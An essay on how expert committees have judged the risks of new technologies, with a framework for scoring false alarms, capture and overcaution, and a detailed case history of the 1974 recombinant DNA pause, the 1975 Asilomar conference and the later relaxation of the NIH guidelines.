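# How well expert committees have judged the risks of new technologies

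## What expert committees are asked to do, and how to tell whether they judged well

Governments regularly face questions that ministers and officials cannot answer from their own knowledge: whether a new vaccine is safe, whether a gas from spray cans damages the ozone layer, whether a kind of laboratory work could start an epidemic. The usual response is to ask specialists. An expert committee is a group of people who owe their places to what they know and who give a joint judgment on a question someone has put to them. It may meet once or sit for decades. EPRS's *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the EU*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, separates permanent committees, which mostly serve long-term policy, from temporary ones with a single remit, and both from the research staff that a government or parliament employs itself. The bodies that matter most for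 the record are these:

- Scientists sometimes call a conference themselves. The standard example is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Almost everyone there worked in the life sciences, as Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, point out.
- The US National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, set up a new study panel for each question a sponsor brings to them.
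- JASON, a group made up mostly of academic scientists, has been a standing consultant to the US government since 1960, chiefly on defence and often in secret.
- The Office of Technology Assessment served a legislature: its staff wrote reports for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995, with outside advisers.
- The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) meets when a crisis calls for it.
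- Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration put narrow questions, for instance whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, to outside committees whose members vote. The agency is free to decide otherwise.

Members of National Academies panels, more than 6,000 a year as of 2016, serve without pay and deliberate in private. Federal agencies pay for most of the studies, but a sponsor has no control over a study's conduct once its task and budget are final. A sponsor may still influence the task's wording beforehand, which can greatly affect the study. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, independent reviewers, anonymous to the panel, review the draft before it is released to the sponsor or the public.

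SAGE works much closer to government decision-makers. Thomas (2023), in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*, dates its formal creation to 2009 and places it alongside the government's chief medical and scientific advisers. It advises COBR, the meeting where British ministers and officials coordinate their response to an emergency.

### Judging, recommending and lending authority

People may ask a committee for a risk judgment or a recommendation. A *risk judgment* states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A *recommendation* states what to do, and it depends on matters where a virologist has no special authority, such as how much of a burden the precaution is and who has to bear it. The UK government tries to keep the two apart. Its guidance treats scientific, technical, economic and legal advice as separate inputs and has SAGE coordinate the scientific and technical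 part. According to Thomas, secretariats in the Cabinet Office then combine the inputs. Other committees deliver a judgment and a recommendation in one document, which can make it hard to tell whether the members thought the danger was large or only that the precaution was a small burden.

Committees also lend authority to decisions, sometimes to ones that the people in charge already favoured. This is not improper in itself. The International Science Council's *Principles and Structures of science advice* says that science advice both informs policy and supports the public trust that policy needs to work. But using committees this way creates a demand for agreement. OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* observes that disputes scientists once had in private now happen in public, where interested parties can use them to confirm or deny positions they already hold. A minister under attack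 will therefore prefer a consensus statement, a single text agreed in the name of the whole committee, usually without recorded dissent. Outsiders then cannot see how divided the members were.

### Four questions that come apart

"Did the committee do well?" can mean at least four things.

One test is whether the committee judged the risk correctly. It can be wrong in two ways. In a *false reassurance*, the committee judges a risk small or absent and serious harm follows. In a *false alarm*, it judges a risk serious and later evidence shows that the risk was small or absent.

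Another question is whether the committee suffered *capture*, meaning that its judgment bent toward the interests of the people who fund it, appoint it or sit on it. Capture is hard to observe, so critics usually count *conflicts of interest*, the financial or professional stakes that could sway a member. POGO (2021), a US watchdog group, counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven with undisclosed ties on a 14-member Academies panel. Since 1997, the law has required federally funded Academies panels to avoid members with direct conflicts, unless their expertise is essential and unavailable elsewhere, and to seek a balance of views. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group, reported serious breaches of both rules, counting any relevant company tie from the previous five years as a direct conflict. Such counts are a reason to look for capture, but they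 don't establish that any judgment was swayed.

*Overcaution* means taking precautions stricter than the evidence available at the time justified. It differs from a false alarm, which only later evidence can reveal.

The last thing to assess is *uptake*, or whether the people who received the advice acted on it. Committees often don't check this. According to the OECD's report, as Piotrowski quotes it, advisory bodies "usually consider that their role ends when the advice is provided".

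Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A captured panel, such as one made up of a manufacturer's consultants, may be right that a product is harmless. A panel with no stake in the outcome can miss a hazard because no instrument of its day could detect it. Capture can also lead a panel to exaggerate a danger, since some researchers get larger budgets when a danger looks large. A committee can be right that a hazard exists and still demand measures far stricter than the hazard warrants. And a government that ignores advice may get a better result only because the advice was bad, which earns it little credit.

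### A hundred suspected hazards

Suppose that 100 technologies come under suspicion and 20 of them are dangerous. A fairly good committee might warn against 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee raises the alarm | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Committee sees no serious risk | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

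The committee classifies 80 of the 100 cases correctly, yet half of its alarms are false. Its alarms are still informative, because each one raises the probability of danger from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, while an all-clear lowers it to about 6 per cent (4 in 68). The share of false alarms also depends on how many suspected hazards are real, which the committee doesn't control. If only 5 of the 100 were dangerous, a committee with the same skill would raise 23 alarms, and 19 of them would be false.

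Whether raising a false alarm was a mistake depends on the stakes. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, which Roulston and Smith (2004) explain with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a harm that would otherwise cost L. If the harm has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than C, or when *p* exceeds C/L. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should therefore shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. If his probabilities are reliable, up to 90 per cent of his alarms could be false under this rule, but the villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms.

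The same rule applies to the hundred hazards. Suppose each precaution costs 10 and each unprevented harm costs 100. A government that follows the committee pays 320 for precautions and loses 400 to the four dangers the committee missed, for a total of 720. Doing nothing would cost 2,000, and guarding against everything would cost 1,000. The sixteen false alarms account for 160 of the 720, but they were still good advice because nobody could tell them from the sixteen true ones when the government had to decide.

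The result depends on the ratio, though. If precautions cost only 5, the threshold is 5 per cent, and even the technologies that the committee cleared are above it, at 6 per cent. The cheapest policy is then to guard against all hundred, which costs 500, compared with 560 for following the committee. The committee's opinion should therefore not affect the decision, even though it is accurate.

By this standard, a precaution was overcautious if the evidence at the time supported a probability of loss below C/L. The threshold is harder to set in real cases. It doubles if the measure prevents only half of the loss. People also disagree about what L is when the loss is in lives, and the people who pay C are often not the people who would suffer L. These complications don't concern the hazard itself, which is one more reason to keep risk judgments separate from recommendations.

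If people stop listening after too many false alarms, a committee that warns at the correct threshold may do less good than one that warns less often. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model of this effect, where compliance rises in step with the threshold for warning and precautions are very cheap, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, far above C/L. They prefer that forecasters publish the probability and leave the decision to others, since a forecaster who adjusts a warning to suit the audience has made assumptions about that audience's costs and tolerance for false alarms. A committee could do the same by stating a probability, but few committees like to do so.

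### Why the record is hard to score

Anyone who looks back at a committee's judgment already knows what happened, and this knowledge distorts the assessment. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were told no outcome, while others were told that one of the four had occurred, often falsely. Students told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57. In all 24 comparisons, those told that an outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and further experiments found that people were largely unaware of this shift. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight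 bias* reports a similar gap, 61 per cent against 50.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always make an event seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the result, but their memory of their own earlier expectations still drifted toward what had happened. That drift is a reason for studies of committees to give more weight to minutes and drafts written before the event than to members' later recollections.

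A bad result also makes the decision look worse. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add years to his life, but kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated the choice to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the choice, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the choice lower when the operation failed.

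Public attention goes to disasters, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can reverse the ranking of good and bad forecasters. In its simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another had the same information but deliberately added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. Over the most extreme 5 per cent of outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

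Forecasters who expect to be assessed only after catastrophes have an incentive to exaggerate risks, because no one will assess their forecasts if no disaster happens (*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, 2023). Those who reassure the public can face severe penalties. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

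Collections of famous cases have this problem too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses case studies to illustrate how much harm neglecting precaution can do, but they don't show how often early warnings prove right. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. For committees, that means listing every alarm and every reassurance, including the dull ones, before looking up the results, but hardly anyone keeps such a list.

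A committee's warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. For example, if a committee warns of an epidemic and people stay at home, the epidemic may die out. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, discusses this problem for models of the Covid-19 pandemic and notes that a defender could excuse any bad model by saying that the disaster would have come if nobody had reacted. That excuse is hard to test without some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Places that ignored the same advice sometimes offer a comparison. Predictions of the form "if nothing changes, then X" can also help, provided that someone can measure how much did change.

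Judgments about rare events are also hard to check, because a single outcome cannot refute a probability other than 0 or 100 per cent. Fischhoff gives the example of a nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can disprove a claim that its chance was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent. The proper test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. It requires many forecasts. If an event happens once in 50 years on average, 50 years of records give an estimate of its annual probability with a standard error about as large as the probability itself.

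The absence of observed harm is also weaker evidence of safety than one might think. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes a "rule of three", by which a harm that has not appeared in *n* cases may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). If 300 patients have had no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

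Where the mechanism is well understood, rarity need not matter. *WARNING* (2010) points to a type of solar eclipse that occurs only 49 times in 10,000 years and that astronomers predict with great accuracy. Committees on new technology seldom have a theory as good as celestial mechanics, and then the reliability of the argument becomes the main issue. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A that may or may not be sound, as

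P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Both inputs are acknowledged guesses, although one cited estimate is that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny of the top ones. A second, independent argument shrinks the gap, which is a good reason to ask a second committee rather than the same people again.

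The opposite mistake is to treat an upper bound on a risk as an estimate of it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* stresses the difference in discussing the safety of particle colliders. A committee that reports a risk of "less than one in a million" may believe that the true risk is zero.

Case histories can show what a committee knew, who sat on it and what happened to its advice, but not how often committees err. Public inquiries can get documents and witnesses that historians may wait decades for, but they mostly follow disasters and so are prone to hindsight bias. Measurement can settle whether a prediction was right, but only for the few risks whose size can eventually be measured. Counts of many cases give rates, which are only as good as the rule used to pick the cases. Experiments can isolate why groups go wrong, but usually with volunteers who have much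 less at stake than members of a real committee.

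## Case history: recombinant DNA, from the 1974 moratorium to the relaxed rules

Few committee judgments are as well documented as the one on recombinant DNA. The scientists kept drafts, letters and tape recordings, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, published volumes of hearings and comments. Historians can therefore compare what people believed in 1974 with what they said once they knew the outcome.

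Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from their main chromosome. To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, mix it with fragments of DNA from another organism and let the ends join. They then return the plasmid to a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. The added DNA usually amounts to less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's DNA, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by Talbot, an NIH official. In the early 1970s, nobody knew whether such a small addition could make a harmless bacterium dangerous.

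### How the pause came about

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, to bacterial genes. One extension of the plan was to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium and a normal resident of the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, so millions of people had already received it, apparently without harm. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH in 1975 and issued the rules that followed, so he was well informed about these events but hardly neutral.

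Pollack was worried partly about the people doing the research. The microbiologist Norman Zinder recalled that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and didn't know how to avoid infecting themselves (quoted in Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Some handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug.

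Berg organised a first meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing cancer in humans. They disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. A participant from Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives the research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the work.

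The National Academy of Sciences became involved through a Gordon Conference that June, one of a series of informal summer meetings for researchers. Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different sources. Two younger scientists asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining participants voted to write to the Academy. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter. In what appears to be an early version, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that certain of the new molecules "are potentially hazardous". The published letter, as Fredrickson summarises it, stated more mildly that some of them might prove hazardous, and neither version was based on any measurement.

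The Academy asked Berg to chair a committee, and he chose the other members. Seven scientists met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. None was a plasmid specialist. When Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist at Stanford, found out, he threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him and several others to sign the committee's. The "Berg letter" of July 1974 had eleven signatures.

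In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also urged caution with animal DNA generally and called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concerns rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen.

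The signatories were worried because strains of *E. coli* commonly live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. Most laboratories, however, used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had adapted so well to laboratory life that it was unlikely to colonize the human gut. The later reassurance concerned K-12, not every strain the signatories might have had in mind.

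As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, though compliance was not guaranteed even in a small field. The NIH had recently begun requiring outside researchers to sign a promise to take precautions before it would share some hybrid viruses with them, and a number of them broke that promise.

### Who came to Asilomar

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg took suggestions for the guest list but settled it himself. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists three groups of invitees: people chosen by session chairs, people doing or planning the research, and people with special knowledge of the hazards. It reports 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Reporters had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended.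 The organisers taped the proceedings but proposed that nobody be allowed to copy or distribute the recordings.

The organizers of the Asilomar conference deliberately kept military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with risks from AI. One of the conference's working groups still warned about weapons in its report and recommended a treaty to ban them. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

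Experts on infectious disease were also scarce. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection for Britain's public health laboratories, asked members of the plasmid working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

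Much of the debate was between subfields, each afraid that outsiders would restrict its work. The plasmid group arrived with a long, strict set of proposals. The virus group, which had misunderstood the schedule, wrote two pages on Sunday night and judged that most experiments could go ahead under the existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis of the NIH was the only dissenter. He wanted the experiments to wait until weakened carrier organisms were available. A day later the group issued a revised, unanimous report that endorsed both physical barriers and weakened organisms.

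On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained the legal consequences that might follow if someone fell ill. One of them, Roger Dworkin, covered negligence, strict liability and the powers of the federal workplace safety agency. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night and wrote a statement.

The participants had until noon the next day to discuss the text. Berg wanted to avoid votes, but the participants forced several. The final one took place after the first lunch bell, with Cohen protesting that he couldn't support a text whose wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour. He explained later that he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The organisers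 then rewrote the text, incorporating written comments received after the meeting and dropping a section that nobody had discussed.

Grace also reports a harsher account from Cohen and Boyer, by way of the author Henry Bourne, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they believed. Both men disliked the process and one of them voted no, so their account needs some discounting. Even without it, a show of hands in the last minutes of a tiring meeting is evidence that the participants preferred this statement to none, but only weak evidence of how large they thought the risk was.

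### Matching containment to guesswork

What they had voted for was a sliding scale. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, lay down that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and admit that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The scale had four levels, each of which added to the one before:

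| Level | Main precautions | Example of the work assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms, in the safest available host |
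| Moderate | Gloves, inward air pressure, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals and birds, and from animal viruses |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested hosts | Some work on established human pathogens |

Experiments above the top of the scale were to be put off. They involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

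The ranking treated DNA from a mammal as more suspect than DNA from a frog because it was thought more likely to contain hidden viruses able to infect people. This reasoning was plausible, but nobody had tested any step of it. The scientists who made the ranking acknowledged this and called for research on how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders their survival. They also expected to lower the standards as knowledge improved.

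On the second day, the British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted the idea of weakening the organism itself, which was the meeting's main technical contribution. It gave the scientists a second barrier that did not depend on how carefully people worked.

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which at first consisted of fourteen scientists, met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. It did not agree on a full set until December 1975. Fredrickson, by then director, surprised its members by insisting on a public hearing, which he held in February 1976. He issued the guidelines on 23 June. They kept four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and added three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant ordinary K-12. EK2 meant a strain weakened so that, on average, only one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.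 For EK3, researchers had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

A rough calculation shows why the rules combined the two kinds of barrier. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spilled one millilitre of an EK2 strain, about ten cells would survive, but if ten litres escaped, about 100,000 would. Crippling the bacteria therefore made small accidents nearly harmless, but it was not enough for large volumes.

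### From the 1976 rules to the relaxed ones

The original guidelines were mandatory only for research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The NIH (1976) expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them, and the other federal agencies that funded such work soon did. No law extended the guidelines to private companies.

Fredrickson, the guidelines' own author, wrote *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* soon after their revision took effect. He says that within six months they clearly needed revision, and he lists two main failings. The drafters had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely it was that K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. The NIH had also promised frequent changes without creating any procedure for making them. "For the next two and a half years", he writes, the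 rules "were to be practically frozen".

Outside pressure slowed the process. Environmental law required a statement on the guidelines' likely effects, which the NIH did not complete until October 1977. In May of that year opponents brought two lawsuits. One, by Friends of the Earth, sought to stop all recombinant research. The other sought to block an experiment that two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, had designed to measure the risk. They planned to put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and see whether exposed mice became infected. The court found for the government in March 1978, and when the tests went ahead, feeding or injecting the live bacteria did not infect the mice. As the suit illustrates, the forbidden or contested experiments were often the ones that could show whether the ban made sense, a problem that had also troubled people at Asilomar.

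Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA by Fredrickson's count and 16 by Talbot's, but none became law. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped work that required tighter containment at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board. Its members included a heating-oil dealer who had once been mayor, a nurse, an engineer, a physician and a social worker, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

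The scientific turning point was a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts reviewed old and new information about K-12 and agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Individual scientists were also moving toward this view, including Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some respects. He came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and wanted easier rules for it, according to the archive's description of his letter (Curtiss 1977).

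Turning this into new guidelines took another eighteen months. The advisory committee's proposal appeared in September 1977, and a two-day hearing followed in December. The NIH published a revised proposal in July 1978, sent it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. After another hearing, the new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. They lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted those the NIH judged least hazardous. They also enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. The change that most affected the pace of later revisions was that anyone could now propose an amendment, which the committee would consider in public. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, exempting more experiments each time, and by August 1982 they no longer covered many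 classes of work.

The main relaxation of the rules, in December 1978, was justified largely by a reappraisal by people who understood gut bacteria, working mostly from existing knowledge rather than new experiments. The NIH did not publish its first plan for a programme of risk-assessment research until 1979. Experiments mattered more in the later rounds, though some scientists complained in 1979 that the results were still too thin to justify a general exemption for K-12 work.

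### A false alarm, and how cautious

Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard. More than thirty years later, Grace found wide agreement that the research had turned out fairly safe. Asilomar was therefore a false alarm for the ordinary cloning of genes in K-12, which is most of what the rules covered. One of the precautions also gave a little false reassurance, because the crippled bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed.

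The verdict has two limits. First, nobody has shown that the experiments on the deferred list, such as those with toxin genes, were harmless, and the good record of K-12 is not evidence about them. Second, the scientists never stated a probability. Many of them may have thought harm unlikely but worth guarding against, in which case they would have expected an uneventful half-century. Still, as Grace points out, anyone who put the risk lower made the better prediction.

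Whether the caution was excessive depends on what people could have known at the time. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge should ignore the absence of accidents since 1975, which is sound given what experiments show about hindsight. Even by that standard, there is evidence that the participants were too cautious. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, told the meeting that K-12 carried a low risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. Their studies, in which people swallowed the strain, appeared in *Nature* on 5 June 1975, the day before *Science* published the Asilomar statement. The plasmid group's report also contained calculations that pointed towards Falmouth's conclusion, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

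Grace found that today's scientists disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She tentatively sides with the predecessors, since most of the relevant scientists thought the concern worth acting on. This is a weak argument because Berg had selected the scientists and few of them had experience with pathogens. A better argument, also in her report, is that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and everyone else's dangerous. We would expect a group with that bias to ask for too little caution in its own work, so its willingness to stop is somewhat more impressive.

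No one seems to have estimated in money what the pause or the guidelines cost, so the evidence is limited to dates and some complaints. The pause lasted seven months and applied to two types of experiment. The guidelines then stood almost unchanged for thirty months, a period Fredrickson called an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology". The clearest example from industry is in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977), which concerns research on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce most antibiotic medicines. The guidelines in practice banned this work, because they required P4 laboratories, which according to the complaint did not exist, and certified safe strains, which nobody had yet developed.

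The 1974 pause and the later relaxation of the rules were separate decisions, made at different times. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pause cost $10 million in lost research time and that an epidemic from a laboratory organism would cost $10 billion. By the cost-loss rule from the wolf fable, the pause was worth it if it lowered the chance of an epidemic by more than one in a thousand. So little was known in 1974 about how altered bacteria behave that a reasonable person could believe it did. Much of the expense was also useful whether or not it prevented an epidemic, because the rules taught basic laboratory hygiene to chemists who badly needed it.

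Keeping the rules unchanged for thirty months is harder to defend. Their costs rose as the field grew, and in June 1977 the people best placed to judge put the probability of harm from K-12 close to zero. By the definition used here, the rules for K-12 were overcautious for about their last eighteen months. The scientists at Asilomar deserve only part of the blame, because they had asked for regular reassessment. The NIH failed to provide for it, and hearings, lawsuits and departmental reviews then delayed the revision.

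The precautions also did not match some of the fears. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that safety procedures halve the chance of escape. The procedures would then halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation. The Asilomar rules made most sense for moderate hazards, and several of the scenarios that frightened people, such as a cancer-causing gut bacterium spreading round the world, were larger than that.

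### Who decided what the question was

Admirers of Asilomar value it as a way of acting when the risks are unknown. Scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, adopted rules in proportion to their best guess of the danger, and said in advance that they would change the rules as evidence arrived. The rules did change, in the direction the scientists had predicted. Grace, who examined whether the conference deserves its reputation, confirms much of this. Scientists kept to the pause, companies adopted the guidelines though they had no duty to, and the guidelines were loosened as new information arrived. She rejects the idea that the conference averted a disaster, since there was probably none to avert. The conference also doesn't show foresight over decades, because the participants were dealing with experiments they could already do.

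The historian Sheldon Krimsky, the strongest critic in the literature, argues that the organisers limited the discussion to experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, which left out commercial and military uses. He also objected to how they chose participants, made decisions and handled dissent, and proposed asking health, environmental and workplace-safety organisations to nominate participants. Two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, replied to Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Krimsky concedes that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issue.

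Both sides are partly right. A four-day meeting that tried to settle eugenics, weapons and laboratory rules together would probably have settled none of them. But Asilomar left weapons off its agenda while the government of five Soviet scientists who attended was building a secret biological weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering. A discussion in California probably would not have stopped the programme. However, the world then heard that scientists had dealt with the dangers of recombinant DNA, when they had dealt only with accidents. Baltimore believes that natural organisms still make more effective weapons, which would make the omission somewhat less serious.

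The Cambridge board's work suggests that lay people can learn enough in 75 hours to judge such a question, which weakens the case for excluding the public. But the board largely endorsed what the scientists had done, which is awkward for critics of that exclusion.

Good evidence supports the charge that scientists wanted to head off legislation. Fredrickson describes this motive, Grace's sources confirm it, and Hogness argued for NIH guidelines and against a federal law in *Letter from David S. Hogness to DeWitt Stetten, Jr*. But not all scientists wanted freedom from rules. According to the archive's summary of a letter, Singer (1977) feared a patchwork of local regulations and wanted the guidelines applied to all such research, including that of private industry. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to do that. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills that followed,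 and in Berg's opinion the prospect of commercial products also helped defeat them.

The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut has made a broader criticism, and returned to it around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. He argues that Asilomar left behind the assumption that scientists decide which risks of a new technology are real, and that the public and the law respond afterwards. Events from 1976 to 1978 count partly against this view, since outsiders got hearings, seats on the committee and a procedure for proposing changes. But they got these only after the scientists had written the first set of rules, and through the same struggles that kept those rules unchanged. Berg believes the scientists earned trust by being open, but there is little sign of that trust in the lawsuits and local bans. Announcing a pause may have led the public to believe that the danger was real, and Fredrickson complained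 that the decision set off "dangerous overreaction".

### Attempts to do it again

People have since proposed Asilomar as a model for other fields, including climate engineering. Grace reports the view that an attempt to apply it to stem cells failed because the dispute was moral, not scientific. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach now because fields are larger and competition is more intense.

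In December 2015 the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on human gene editing in Washington, and Baltimore chaired the organising committee. Its closing statement called it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and some had advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. In 1971, by contrast, Berg had reconsidered a planned experiment after one telephone call from a colleague.

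That is a clear but narrow failure to follow the advice. One team is known to have defied it, while a great many laboratories with the same tools did not. The 1974 pause had the advantage that every laboratory able to break it depended on a few funders and a circle of colleagues who all knew one another. The 2015 statement also made broad agreement in society a condition, though nobody had a way of measuring it.

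In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Participants came from well beyond molecular biology, and the programme included biological weapons. Groups of participants wrote separate short appeals instead of a single statement for everyone to vote on. This avoided the kind of rushed consensus that Cohen had protested against in 1975, but left funders without a text to adopt the next day.

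One subject discussed was mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms share it. A mirror bacterium would be built from the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences recognise molecules by their shape. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group asked researchers not to make a mirror bacterium, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

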